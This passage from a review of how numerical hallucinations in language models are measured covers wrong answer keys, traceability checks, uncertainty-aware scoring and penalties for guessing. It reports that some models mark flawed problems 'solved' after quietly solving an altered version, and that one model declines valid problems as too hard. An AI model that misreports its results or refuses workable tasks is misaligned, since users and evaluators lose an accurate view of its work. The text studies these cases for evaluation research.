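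The 90 feet per minute is a real value for a different steel, and this kind of error may be common. Human annotators examined 256 numerical claims for Alfaqeeh and colleagues and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A search for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures. *VERDICT* (2026), a study that extracted data from chemistry articles, counts 98.3% of 235 numeric fields as traceable, including 15 whose values appear in the article under the wrong field.

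In the satellite test records, the limit on the panels' vibration is 65 g, which engineers stay under by reducing the shaking at certain frequencies. Qwen-plus also entered 65 g as the level at which to abort the test. The records state no abort level, and the ones set in the measurement files were higher, at 81.83 g and 129.69 g. A program that required a quotation for each value accepted the error because the quoted sentence contains 65 g. Wu and colleagues caught it by adding a rule that the quotation must mention aborting.

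Checking a number's context helps, but it also rejects many numbers that the source supports. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tries up to ten slightly different numbers in the same place, and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them. Of 85 certified numbers, 78 were traceable to the right source. But the program certified only 23% of all the claims, and in two samples of the rest, 57% and 72% were also traceable.

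Wu and colleagues got a similar result. Their stricter quotation check removed 61 values, 53 of them correct, often because the model had shortened the quotation. A user can look up an unverified number, but an evaluator who counted all 61 as hallucinations would have been wrong about 87% of them.

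## When the reference value is wrong or disputed

If a reference value is wrong, correct answers look like hallucinations, and models that repeat the mistake get credit. Exact matching, tolerances and acceptable ranges all assume that the reference value is more trustworthy than the model's answer. Whether that is true depends on where the reference value came from, because different kinds of references tend to have different kinds of errors.

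| Kind of reference | How it tends to fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | Misprints, or values for other conditions | A chart gives a 13/64-inch drill as 4.159 mm instead of 5.159 mm |
| Textbook answer | Unstated conventions | Two common conventions for air give enthalpies about 126 kJ/kg apart |
| Measurement | Scatter, and dependence on test conditions | A No. 7 drill cuts 0.0038 inch oversize on average, but single holes differ |
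| Code that implements a protocol | The programmer misreads the protocol | A program adds the wrong extra layer to a shielding wall |
| Database of simulated values | Approximations in the simulation | A simulation puts a superconductor's critical temperature at 32.7 K, but experiments give about 39 K |
| Value written by a language model | Misreading, or a plausible invention | A model apparently mistakes a patient's hemoglobin for albumin |

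Reference values from tables, textbook answers and measurements are the easiest to check, because someone else has often published the same quantity. Code, simulations and language models can produce values that nobody has published, so the evaluator has little to compare them with.

### Code that follows the wrong rule

A reference value can be open to dispute even when it comes from a program that implements an official protocol. Nusrat used such programs for the medical physics test. Of the nine answers marked wrong for the best four models, four followed NCRP Report 151, the US guidance on shielding radiotherapy rooms, on points where the test departs from the report or leaves something out.

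All four answers concern the thickness of a wall that the treatment beam doesn't hit directly. The wall still has to stop radiation leaking from the machine and radiation scattering off the patient. The physicist calculates a thickness for each. If the two are close, the physicist takes the thicker one and adds a half-value layer, which is enough material to halve the radiation.

The thickness of that layer depends on which radiation it has to stop. The report's worked examples use the layer for leakage, which penetrates further than scatter. The rule in Nusrat's questions is instead to use the layer for whichever radiation needs the thicker wall. When scatter needs the thicker wall, the wall in the answer key is too thin, by 1.3% in two published examples. Gemini 4 Argon followed the report on two such questions and was marked wrong on both. A strict examiner could defend those marks because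 the model ignored a rule stated in the question, but a hospital would want the wall that the report requires.

The other two answers involve the use factor, the share of a week's treatment during which the beam points in a given range of directions. The questions don't give this factor for scattered radiation. The answer key uses 1, which matches an equation in the report. But the report's worked examples use 1/4 when the scattering angle is 30 degrees, which makes the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both used 1/4 on the same 30-degree question. The right factor depends on how a clinic treats its patients, so the question has no single correct answer unless it states the factor.

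Nusrat kept the original grading but calculated what would change if the grader accepted every answer that followed the report. Twelve more answers, from six models, would be marked correct. Gemini 4 Argon would rise from 99.5% to 100%, and GPT-6.1 Sol from 99.7% to 99.8%. These changes are small, but errors in a key matter more as models improve. If a key is wrong on 0.5% of questions, it accounts for about one in 20 of the errors marked against a model that makes real errors on 10% of questions, but about half of those marked against a model that makes real errors on 0.5%.

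Before running the test, Nusrat had checked the code against a second program, written without reading the first one's solving code. Both programs answered the same 60,000 questions, and their answers differed by at most 1.3 parts in 10¹⁵, about as close as ordinary computer arithmetic allows. But both programs followed the same written specification, so both modelled the same wall as too thin.

The second program did reveal five questions that allowed more than one method, including the shielding question. Nusrat rewrote the shielding question by adding a rule to the specification, and that rule contradicts the report. Nusrat found the error only after the test runs, when reading the report itself.

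Comparing the code with published examples is a better check, but Nusrat found suitable examples or tables for only four of the ten types of calculation, and even those have gaps. For instance, the examples for treatment-beam calculations don't test the distance correction that Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept leaving out. Medical physicists have not yet reviewed the questions or the answer key.

### An audit of a medical answer key

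Nusrat chose code partly because of problems in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for the severity of pneumonia. It has about 11,000 questions covering 55 calculations. Its developers used GPT-3.5 to match notes to questions, GPT-4 to pull the relevant facts from each note, and scripts to calculate the reference values.

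In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test questions in the original release. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each note and question, along with web search and a tool for running code, but hid the original answer. They ran five copies of the model separately on each question and generally accepted a new answer when at least four copies agreed, or when three agreed and another came close.

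This produced new answers for 887 questions. In 220 cases the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the copies agreed that the note lacked information needed for the calculation. Together these make up 27.3% of the test. The remaining 160 questions, on which the copies couldn't agree, are probably harder than average and may contain more errors.

The mistakes were of three kinds. Sometimes GPT-4 had extracted the wrong fact. In one case, it apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that no living patient could have. Some scripts were wrong, including one that counted part of a coma score twice. Other questions made no medical sense, such as one that asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low.

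Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence, so physicians worked out their own answers to 50 of the most disputed questions. The new key agreed with the physicians on 37 of them, and the original key on 10. This strongly favors the new key, although about a quarter of its answers were still wrong by the physicians' standard. The comparison is also imperfect, because only one physician answered each question and, for most whole-number scores, Ye and colleagues counted a difference of one point as agreement.

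The 27.3% is therefore only an estimate of the key's error rate. If the original answer were right in a fifth of disputed cases, as it was in the physicians' sample, about 22% of the key would be wrong. The true share could be lower, because the new key may be wrong more often when the disagreement is small, or higher, because 160 questions remain unresolved. Ye and colleagues report that another group, after a review by clinicians, recommended removing 10.3% of the questions. Even that share is large enough to distort a comparison between good models.

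Ye and colleagues graded the same answers from four leading models of early 2026 against the original and corrected answer keys. With the original key, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4%, which was 16 to 23 points lower than with the corrected one. An evaluator who trusted the original key would have counted many correct answers as numerical errors. Some of the gain from the corrected key may be undeserved, because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied most of the corrected answers, and a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would get credit for them.

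Errors in an answer key can also spread to new models, because developers use these keys for training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one with the original answers and the other with the recomputed ones. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained with the original answers averaged 38.4%, and the other averaged 51.9%.

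### Faithful copies of simulated values

The MedCalc-Bench errors were mistakes that a careful reader could find and correct. A database of simulated values can be wrong even if nobody has made a mistake, because the simulation method is approximate.

*AGAPI-Agents* (Lee, Ely and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on properties of well-known materials. The model answered with and without access to a database of materials properties and related tools, and its answers were compared with experimental values. The database's developers had calculated these properties with density functional theory, a method that approximates how electrons behave in a material.

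| Property | Materials | Average error from memory | Average error with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 55 | 0.353 eV | 0.495 eV |
| Superconducting critical temperature | 38 | 0.681 K | 3.378 K |
| Bulk modulus | 45 | 7.88 GPa | 5.73 GPa |

Looking up the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, increased the average error by 40%. For the critical temperature, below which a material conducts without resistance, lookup made the error almost five times as large. It also increased the error in estimates of the maximum efficiency of solar cells by 63%. Lookup reduced the error only for bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression, by 27%.

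The result for a fifth property, the dielectric constant, is unclear. Lookup increases the error by 86% in the original version of the paper, from December 2025, but reduces it by 46%, from 2.88 to 1.54, in a later revision. An increase from 1.54 to 2.88 would be 87%, so one version seems to have swapped the two figures.

The revision also separates errors in the database from errors by the model. For all 53 materials with a band gap in the database, the model repeated the database's figure exactly. An evaluator who used the database as the answer key would give the model a perfect score, but its answers differ from experiment by about half an electron volt on average.

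The size of that error depends largely on which approximation the simulation used. Lee and colleagues compared three sets of database values with experiment. The average error was 1.42 eV for the crudest method, 0.48 eV for the method behind the values the model had looked up, and 0.27 eV for the most accurate. Only six materials had values from the most accurate method, so its advantage is uncertain, but the gap between the other two is large. A question about band gap should specify a measured or a calculated value, and the answer key should name the method behind any calculated one.

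Errors in the database don't account for all of the error in the model's critical temperatures. For the 13 materials that Lee and colleagues examined in detail, the database was off by 3.38 K on average, while the model's answers were off by 5.77 K. They found that the model sometimes replaced the database's figure with one from memory, and suggest that for famous superconductors the figure from memory is often closer to experiment. For these 13 materials, however, copying the database would have given more accurate answers on average.

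The materials in these tests appear in textbooks and on Wikipedia, which helps models that answer from memory. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried 57 crystals with defects and 60 hypothetical compounds. The average band-gap error was below 0.005 eV with tools, compared with 1.25 to 1.86 eV without them. But for the crystals with defects, the reference values came from a machine-learning program that is also one of the system's tools, so the small error shows that the model reported the program's output accurately, not that the output is close to a real crystal's band gap.

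### Ranges extracted from manuals

In some systems a language model sets the reference values. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a 3D printer's instruction file for bad settings before printing starts. One model extracts the settings from the file. Another reads the manuals for the printer and the plastic and lists the recommended range for each setting. An ordinary program calculates how far each setting falls outside its range, as a fraction of the range's width. If the recommended range were 200 to 220 °C and the setting were 230 °C, the result would be 0.5. A third model predicts whether the part will be good or have one of four defects.

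Eslaminia and colleagues had considered letting the models supply ranges from memory, but in early tests those ranges could differ from the ones in the manuals. They had the models extract the ranges from documents instead, which is an improvement because each range can be traced to its source. However, they didn't measure how accurate the extraction was. They report that the models did it "reasonably well" in a preliminary inspection, and otherwise judged the ranges by how well the whole system predicted defects.

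That test is indirect. In a trial with 40 files, average accuracy varied only from 79.2% to 81.7% across the models that set the ranges, but from 72.5% to 85.8% across the models that made the final decision. The ranges may have been equally good or equally flawed, or the final model may not have relied on them much.

The printed parts are better evidence because someone inspected each one. The best version of the system classified 87.5% of 200 parts correctly, compared with 59.5% for a single model that read only the instruction file. Most of its errors were good parts classified as bad. Some of those parts came out well despite settings outside the nominal ranges, because the effects of different settings can offset each other. A manual's range is a recommendation, so an evaluator who used it as the acceptable range would mark some workable settings as wrong.

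### Whether agreement shows correctness

Checking thousands of reference values by hand takes a lot of work. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on models to check each other on a set of 57,750 engineering questions. GPT-5 Mini wrote the reference answers, and no human experts verified them. Seven models then answered about a tenth of the questions, and three model judges compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5.

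Naser and colleagues reason that if a reference were hallucinated, strong models would give a different, correct answer, and the judges would mark them down for disagreeing with the reference. The three strongest models in the study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, scored 3 or lower on 1.7% of the questions. Naser and colleagues treat this percentage as an upper bound on the share of hallucinated references.

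The argument would work if strong models never repeated an error in the reference and judges always noticed the disagreement. Suppose instead that a share s of the wrong references escapes notice, either because the strong models make the same mistake or because the judges let the difference pass. If the share of questions with low scores is f, then

share of wrong references ≤ f ÷ (1 − s)

With f at 1.7%, the upper bound is 1.7% if no errors escape, 3.4% if half escape and 17% if nine in ten escape. Naser and colleagues didn't measure what share of errors escape, so their result doesn't establish an upper bound.

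OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the references, as well as the top-scoring model, GPT-5, and one of the judges. Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the references affect all models equally and so don't distort the rankings, but a model that tends to make the same errors as GPT-5 Mini would gain from them. GPT-5 may have come first because it was the best of the seven, but the scores can't rule out that references written by a related model raised its score.

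The 1.7% is also weak evidence about numerical answers in particular, because calculation is only one of seven question types in the set, which also include definitions and explanations. A judge can give a well-explained answer 4 out of 5 even if its final figure differs from the reference. All three strong models scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, which leaves nearly 30% where the scores show neither clear agreement nor clear disagreement.

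Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B both gave 0.82 inch for the No. 82 drill in Hoang and colleagues' test. These are small, old models, but newer ones can share errors too. In a follow-up experiment, Nusrat gave six models 20 worksheets that all left out the distance correction described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 17 of them, GPT-6 Luna 16 and gpt-oss-120b 18. Together these three models failed to accept a worksheet only nine times, so all three must have accepted at least 11 of the same worksheets, and an answer key based on their agreement would have contained at least 11 wrong values.

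The three stronger models in the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, caught the omission in every worksheet. Agreement between strong models is therefore better evidence than agreement between weaker ones, at least for this calculation. Nusrat chose the error after seeing it in the main test, so the experiment doesn't measure how common shared errors are.

A model's disagreement with a reference value can also mislead. When Nusrat showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 only a colleague's final number, the model accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones. An evaluator who used it to look for errors in an answer key would have replaced correct values with wrong ones.

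Agreement between two separate calculations is good evidence against a random slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, because both are unlikely to contain the same one. It does little to rule out a shared misunderstanding, so a check is more useful when it draws on different information, as when a physician reads the patient's notes or someone compares the code with the original protocol.

### Scoring with an uncertain reference

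Testing laboratories have a long-established way of dealing with imperfect references. In proficiency testing, an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. The international standard ISO 13528 sets out several scores for this. The simplest is the z-score:

z = (result − assigned value) ÷ σ

Here σ is the spread that the organizer considers acceptable for the purpose. A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable. A score in between is a warning.

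This score treats the assigned value as exact. The standard allows that only when the assigned value's standard uncertainty u, roughly its typical error, is less than 0.3σ. When u is larger, the organizer can use a modified score, z′, which adds the uncertainty to the denominator:

z′ = (result − assigned value) ÷ √(σ² + u²)

The En number is for laboratories that report an uncertainty with their result. It divides the difference by the two uncertainties combined:

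En = (result − assigned value) ÷ √(U_result² + U_assigned²)

Each U is an expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty, and the range within ±U of a value should include the true value about 95% of the time. An En number between −1 and 1 means the two values agree within their stated uncertainties.

Suppose a model gives a material's band gap as 2.3 ± 0.2 eV, the reference value is 2.0 eV, and the evaluator sets σ at 0.1 eV. The reference value could come from a careful measurement with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 eV, or from a simulation with a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 eV, similar to the average error of the band gaps that Lee and colleagues' model looked up.

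| Score | Measured reference (u = 0.02 eV) | Simulated reference (u = 0.5 eV) |
|---|---|---|
| z | 3.0, unacceptable | 3.0, unacceptable |
| z′ | 2.9, warning | 0.6, acceptable |
| En | 1.5, disagrees | 0.3, agrees |

The difference of 0.3 eV is good reason to doubt the answer if the reference value was measured. If it was simulated, the reference's own likely error is larger than 0.3 eV, so the evaluator can't tell whether the answer is wrong. A fixed tolerance of 5% would reject the answer in both cases.

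With these scores, almost any answer passes if the reference is very uncertain. "Acceptable" in the last column means only that the reference is too uncertain to show an error. An answer can also pass on the En number if it includes a large uncertainty, much as a wide range makes it easier to pass a containment test. Most language-model answers include no uncertainty, so z′ is the more practical choice.

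None of the language-model tests described so far scores answers this way. Düzkar and Nusrat considered some sources of uncertainty when setting their tolerances, but both treated the reference as exact. Ye and colleagues described reference values as fallible estimates but still graded each answer against a single value, although they set aside the 160 questions on which the copies of Gemini couldn't agree. An evaluator could similarly count an answer as undecided when it falls outside the tolerance but within the reference's own uncertainty.

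## Wrong, invented or declined: which answers count as hallucinations

An evaluator with a reliable answer key can count how many of a model's numbers are wrong. Researchers often report that count as a hallucination rate. But a model can give a wrong number because it made the number up, recalled the value of something else, or made an arithmetic error. It can also give no number, which is sometimes the right answer.

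Definitions of hallucination differ on which of these failures they include. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, quotes a dictionary definition of hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI program. By that definition, any believable wrong number counts. Kalai and colleagues use a similarly broad definition, and their examples include models that counted two, three or seven Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

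*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), a test of engineering calculations, defines a hallucination much more narrowly, as a value, constant or equation "that exists in no engineering reference". GPT-4o's answer of 0.0120 inch for the No. 82 drill is a hallucination by the dictionary's definition but not by *ENGTRACE*'s, because drill charts list 0.0120 inch as the diameter of the No. 83 drill.

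### Five ways to be wrong and two ways to decline

| Kind of answer | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The value or formula exists nowhere | Llama 3.1 8B supported 0.082 inch for a No. 82 drill with a nonexistent conversion formula |
| Misremembering | The value is real but belongs to something else | GPT-4o gave the No. 83 drill's diameter for the No. 82 |
| Wrong method | The calculation uses the wrong formula or omits a step | Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a distance correction, so its radiation settings were at least 3% too high |
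| Arithmetic slip | The method is right but a sum is wrong | 0.2500 − 0.0487 = 0.2113 inch, instead of 0.2013 |
| Wrong unit | The digits are right but the unit isn't | "0.2010 mm" for a No. 7 drill |
| Justified abstention | The model gives no number because none exists or the question lacks information | "Helium has no melting point at normal pressure" |
| Unjustified abstention | The model gives no number although one exists | GPT-4o answered that numbered drills stop at No. 80 when asked about No. 84 |

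A plain error rate combines the first five, and usually the last one too. That is enough for someone who only wants to know how often to trust the model, but much less useful for someone trying to fix the errors. A drill chart helps with misremembering and a calculator helps with slips, but neither corrects a wrong method.

One answer can also contain several failures. Gull and colleagues include a question that asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas and supplies the formula and every input. Qwen3-235B, an open model, converted grams to kilograms and angstroms to meters, although the formula's constant works only with the original units. The division it wrote out equals about 7 × 10¹³ pascal-seconds, which is far too high for a gas. The model instead reported 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, a plausible viscosity but about three times the correct one.

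The first error is in the units, and the division is also wrong by a factor of 10^18. The final exponent seems to come from typical gas viscosities rather than from the calculation, so it could arguably be called an invention as well.

### Expert readings of 137 wrong answers

Gull and colleagues handle such overlaps by putting the categories in order. Their test has 150 templates from five branches of engineering. Each template is a short program that generates a problem and computes every step of its solution. They then took 137 answers that a separate grading program had marked wrong. The answers came from two closed models (Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini) and two open ones (Google's Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b).

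Three experts in the relevant branch read each full answer without knowing which model had written it. They went through six questions in a fixed order, starting with hallucination and ending with calculation, and stopped at the first yes, so they labeled each answer by its most fundamental error rather than by the consequences of that error. The table lists the categories in that order.

| Category | Meaning | Answers, by majority | Individual readings |
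|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | a value, constant or equation found in no engineering reference | 3 | 7 |
| Setup or assumption | the problem is framed wrongly from the start | 13 | 37 |
| Formula or principle | right setup, wrong equation | 23 | 73 |
| Unit or dimension | a missing conversion or a wrong unit | 0 | 1 |
| Sign or direction | a wrong sign or physical direction | 4 | 11 |
| Calculation | only the arithmetic or algebra is wrong | 87 | 261 |
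| No error | the answer is correct, or the question allows it | 7 | 21 |

The experts agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Of these 137 answers, 130 (95%) are hallucinations if every wrong answer counts as one, but only three (2%) are under the paper's definition. All seven hallucination readings concerned gpt-oss-20b, and the other three models had none.

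The 2% shouldn't be applied to other kinds of technical question. The problems that produced it typically supply the inputs, as the viscosity question did, so a model has few chances to invent any. When Hoang and colleagues asked for drill diameters, the model had to remember the whole answer. A test made up of such questions would produce far fewer calculation errors and many more invented or misremembered values.

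The near absence of unit errors may also partly reflect how they were counted. The experts reached the unit question only after ruling out the first three categories, so a unit error that followed a wrong formula went uncounted. The grader may have missed others, because it accepts a number that matches the reference after multiplication by a common unit factor, such as 1,000 for meters and millimeters, and the published rule doesn't check the unit written beside the number. An answer wrong by exactly such a factor could pass and never reach the experts. In Tong and colleagues' wireless test, by contrast, unit errors were common.

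Seven of the answers marked wrong were not wrong, and four of those came from gpt-oss-20b. The five best models in the main test gave 126 answers that the grader marked incorrect, but 38 of these were within 0.2% of the reference value and failed because the question had asked for a particular number of digits. An engineer might mark these answers down, but few people would call them hallucinations.

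Different categories of error seem to have different remedies. Most of the wrong answers from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B were calculation errors, and both models improved with more time to reason: GPT-5.4 mini rose from 85.2% to 96.9% and Gemma 4 26B from 87.2% to 94.2%. The model with the most conceptual errors, gpt-oss-20b, gained 6.8 points when Gull and colleagues supplied the equations, partly because fewer of its answers ran out of space. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini barely changed with the same equations.

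### Telling recall from guessing

The experts could read each calculation to see where it went wrong. A number that a model gives from memory comes with no working, so it is hard to tell whether the model recalled it or guessed. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, use the number's digits to judge which it did.

Suppose the true value is 3.47. A model that can only estimate the value will often get the 3 right, but then has only about a one in ten chance of matching the 4, and the same chance of matching the 7. A model that has memorized the value and gets the 3 right will nearly always get the other digits too. To distinguish estimation from memorization, the evaluator calculates what share of the answers that match the first digit also match the second, then repeats this for the third.

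Busch and colleagues asked nine models for properties of elements and molecules without giving them any example values. The models came from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and newer models have since replaced them all.

| Property | Still matching at the second digit | Still matching at the third digit |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points listed on Wikipedia | 81.7% | 83.8% |
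| Solubility in water | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Antiviral strength, from data newer than the models | 9.3% | 11.3% |

The models had clearly memorized the atomic weights and most of the boiling points. Their solubility figures look like guesses, even though the dataset had been public for years. The guesses were good, typically having a correlation of 0.78 with the measured values. When these models give a solubility to three digits, the first is informative and the other two are close to random.

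The method needs values with at least three significant digits and many questions, so it can't classify a single answer. Busch and colleagues also point out that it doesn't rule out an imprecise memory of the right value.

The test also can't distinguish misremembering from invention, because it compares each answer only with the correct value. GPT-4o's answer of 0.0120 inch matches the correct 0.0125 in the first two significant digits and is wrong in the third, just as a guess would be. To detect misremembering, the evaluator also has to look for the answer among the values of similar items. All ten wrong diameters from the closed models appear elsewhere in the drill chart, which suggests that those models misremembered the values rather than inventing them.

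Arbitrary values like these are especially hard to learn. Kalai and colleagues show that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The diameter of a No. 89 drill appears in far fewer documents than atomic weights do.

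### Questions with no right number

An evaluator can test for invention alone by asking for a number that doesn't exist. Any number the model gives is then wrong, regardless of the tolerance or reference value chosen.

Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025), in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, asked small open models for the melting point of each chemical element. The paper shows results for three models, with one, two and three billion parameters. All three gave a melting point for helium, which has none at normal pressure because it stays liquid however cold it gets. They also gave melting points for elements that decay too quickly for anyone to measure one. The larger models got more of the real melting points right but were no better at leaving out the nonexistent ones.

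This is weak evidence about the assistants that people use. The models had completed only the first stage of training, so they had not been taught to answer questions or to decline. The prompt also began with two worked examples that both ended in a number. Ehrenhofer and colleagues suggest instructing the model to answer "NaN" (not a number) if no value exists, but they report no results for this.

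Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes a much larger test called RIKER. Roig first fills a database with invented facts, then uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the facts come first, Roig knows what the documents contain and what they leave out. Some questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. Others are about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right answer to both kinds is "unknown" or "not applicable", and Roig counts anything else as fabrication.

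This measures whether the documents support the answers, and the fabricated answers include names and dates as well as numbers. In the most detailed version, ten open models each answered 1,200 questions eight times, 600 about facts in the documents and 600 about facts that weren't there. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correct when the fact was there | Fabricated when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
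| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 45.0% |
| Granite 4 Small | 67.5% | 54.5% |

The ten models rank in nearly the same order on finding facts as on resisting fabrication, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, so Roig's conclusion that the first doesn't predict the second is too strong. But fabrication rates still differ widely among the models that are good at finding facts. DeepSeek-V3.1 found facts almost as well as GLM-4.5 but fabricated eight times as often.

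A model that answers few questions correctly can also have a low fabrication rate, so an evaluator has to report both figures. In another part of the test, with longer documents, Llama 3.2 1B fabricated 32.9% of the time, slightly less than the far larger Llama 3.1 405B at 35.4%. But it answered only 7.8% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 69.9% for the larger model.

Roig's design would be easy to adapt to machining. A test could mix questions about real drill sizes with one asking for the diameter of a No. 150 drill, which no standard chart lists.

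### Problems that can't be solved

A calculation can also have no right answer if the problem describes something physically impossible. Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a flawed version that changes one value or assumption. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down, and the calculation shows that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm below where it started.

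The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and Yang and Wang counted a flawed problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only two. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version of the problem, but still gave the status as "solved". For the beam problem, the corrected version left out the gauge reading.

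Whether these 11 replies count as hallucinations depends on how they are used. An engineer reading them would see the warning and a correct solution to a slightly different problem, but a program that read only the status and the numbers would accept a solution to an unsolvable problem. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, which such a program would miss. Older models made worse mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out the flaw in eight of the problems it failed to reject, but still gave numbers for the impossible situation in five of those eight.

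Language models rather than engineers sorted the replies into these types, although numerical checks confirmed the corrected solutions. The rejection counts can also vary between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in its first three runs but only 12 in a later one, and Yang and Wang couldn't tell why.

The valid problems were essential because without them, the open model gpt-oss-120b would have appeared to have some ability to spot flaws. It rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of the valid ones, giving as its only reason that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. All 24 replies were abstentions, and none was based on a flaw in the problem.

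### Making a wrong number cost more than no number

As Kalai and colleagues argue, a test that gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions rewards guessing, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

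They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − c × (1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets

c = t ÷ (1 − t)

The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of a drill's diameter.

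| Confidence threshold t | Penalty c | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | abstain |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | abstain |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions about drill diameters correctly. On the remaining 40, A guesses and gets four right, while B abstains. On accuracy alone, A wins by 64 to 60. If each wrong answer subtracts 3 points, A loses 108 points for its 36 wrong answers and scores −44, while B still scores 60.

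Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They also want the main tests that developers compete on to include the penalty. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if every other test kept rewarding guessing.

### The case against penalties

A penalty works as intended only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as often overconfident, partly because their later training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart that shows this for GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training but less closely after reinforcement learning. A penalized score therefore depends on both the model's knowledge and how well its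 confidence matches its accuracy, and a low score doesn't show which of the two is lacking.

The size of the penalty is also hard to justify. Kalai and colleagues accept that it should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer would do, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem and the user. With a penalty of 9, a model that gets 89 of 100 diameters right and 11 wrong scores −10, which is worse than a model that never answers. A machinist who checks every diameter against a chart would find the first model far more useful, but the penalty may be about right for one who drills without checking.

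Encouraging models to decline can also reduce the number of problems they solve. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models after replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect. The table shows the results. Sonnet 5 completed only some of its runs, so its figures cover 16 pairs instead of 30.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, before and after | Valid problems solved, before and after |
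|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 |

The gains from the change clearly outweighed the losses for three of the models, but Sonnet 5.5 gained three rejections and lost four solutions. There was no penalty, so this isn't a direct test of the proposal, but it shows that a model that abstains more may solve fewer problems.

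Penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong and a model's answer is right, the model misses out on 1 point under accuracy scoring. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, its score is 4 points lower than it should be. On a test like the original MedCalc-Bench, where perhaps a fifth of the reference values were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 20 out of 100 with that penalty.

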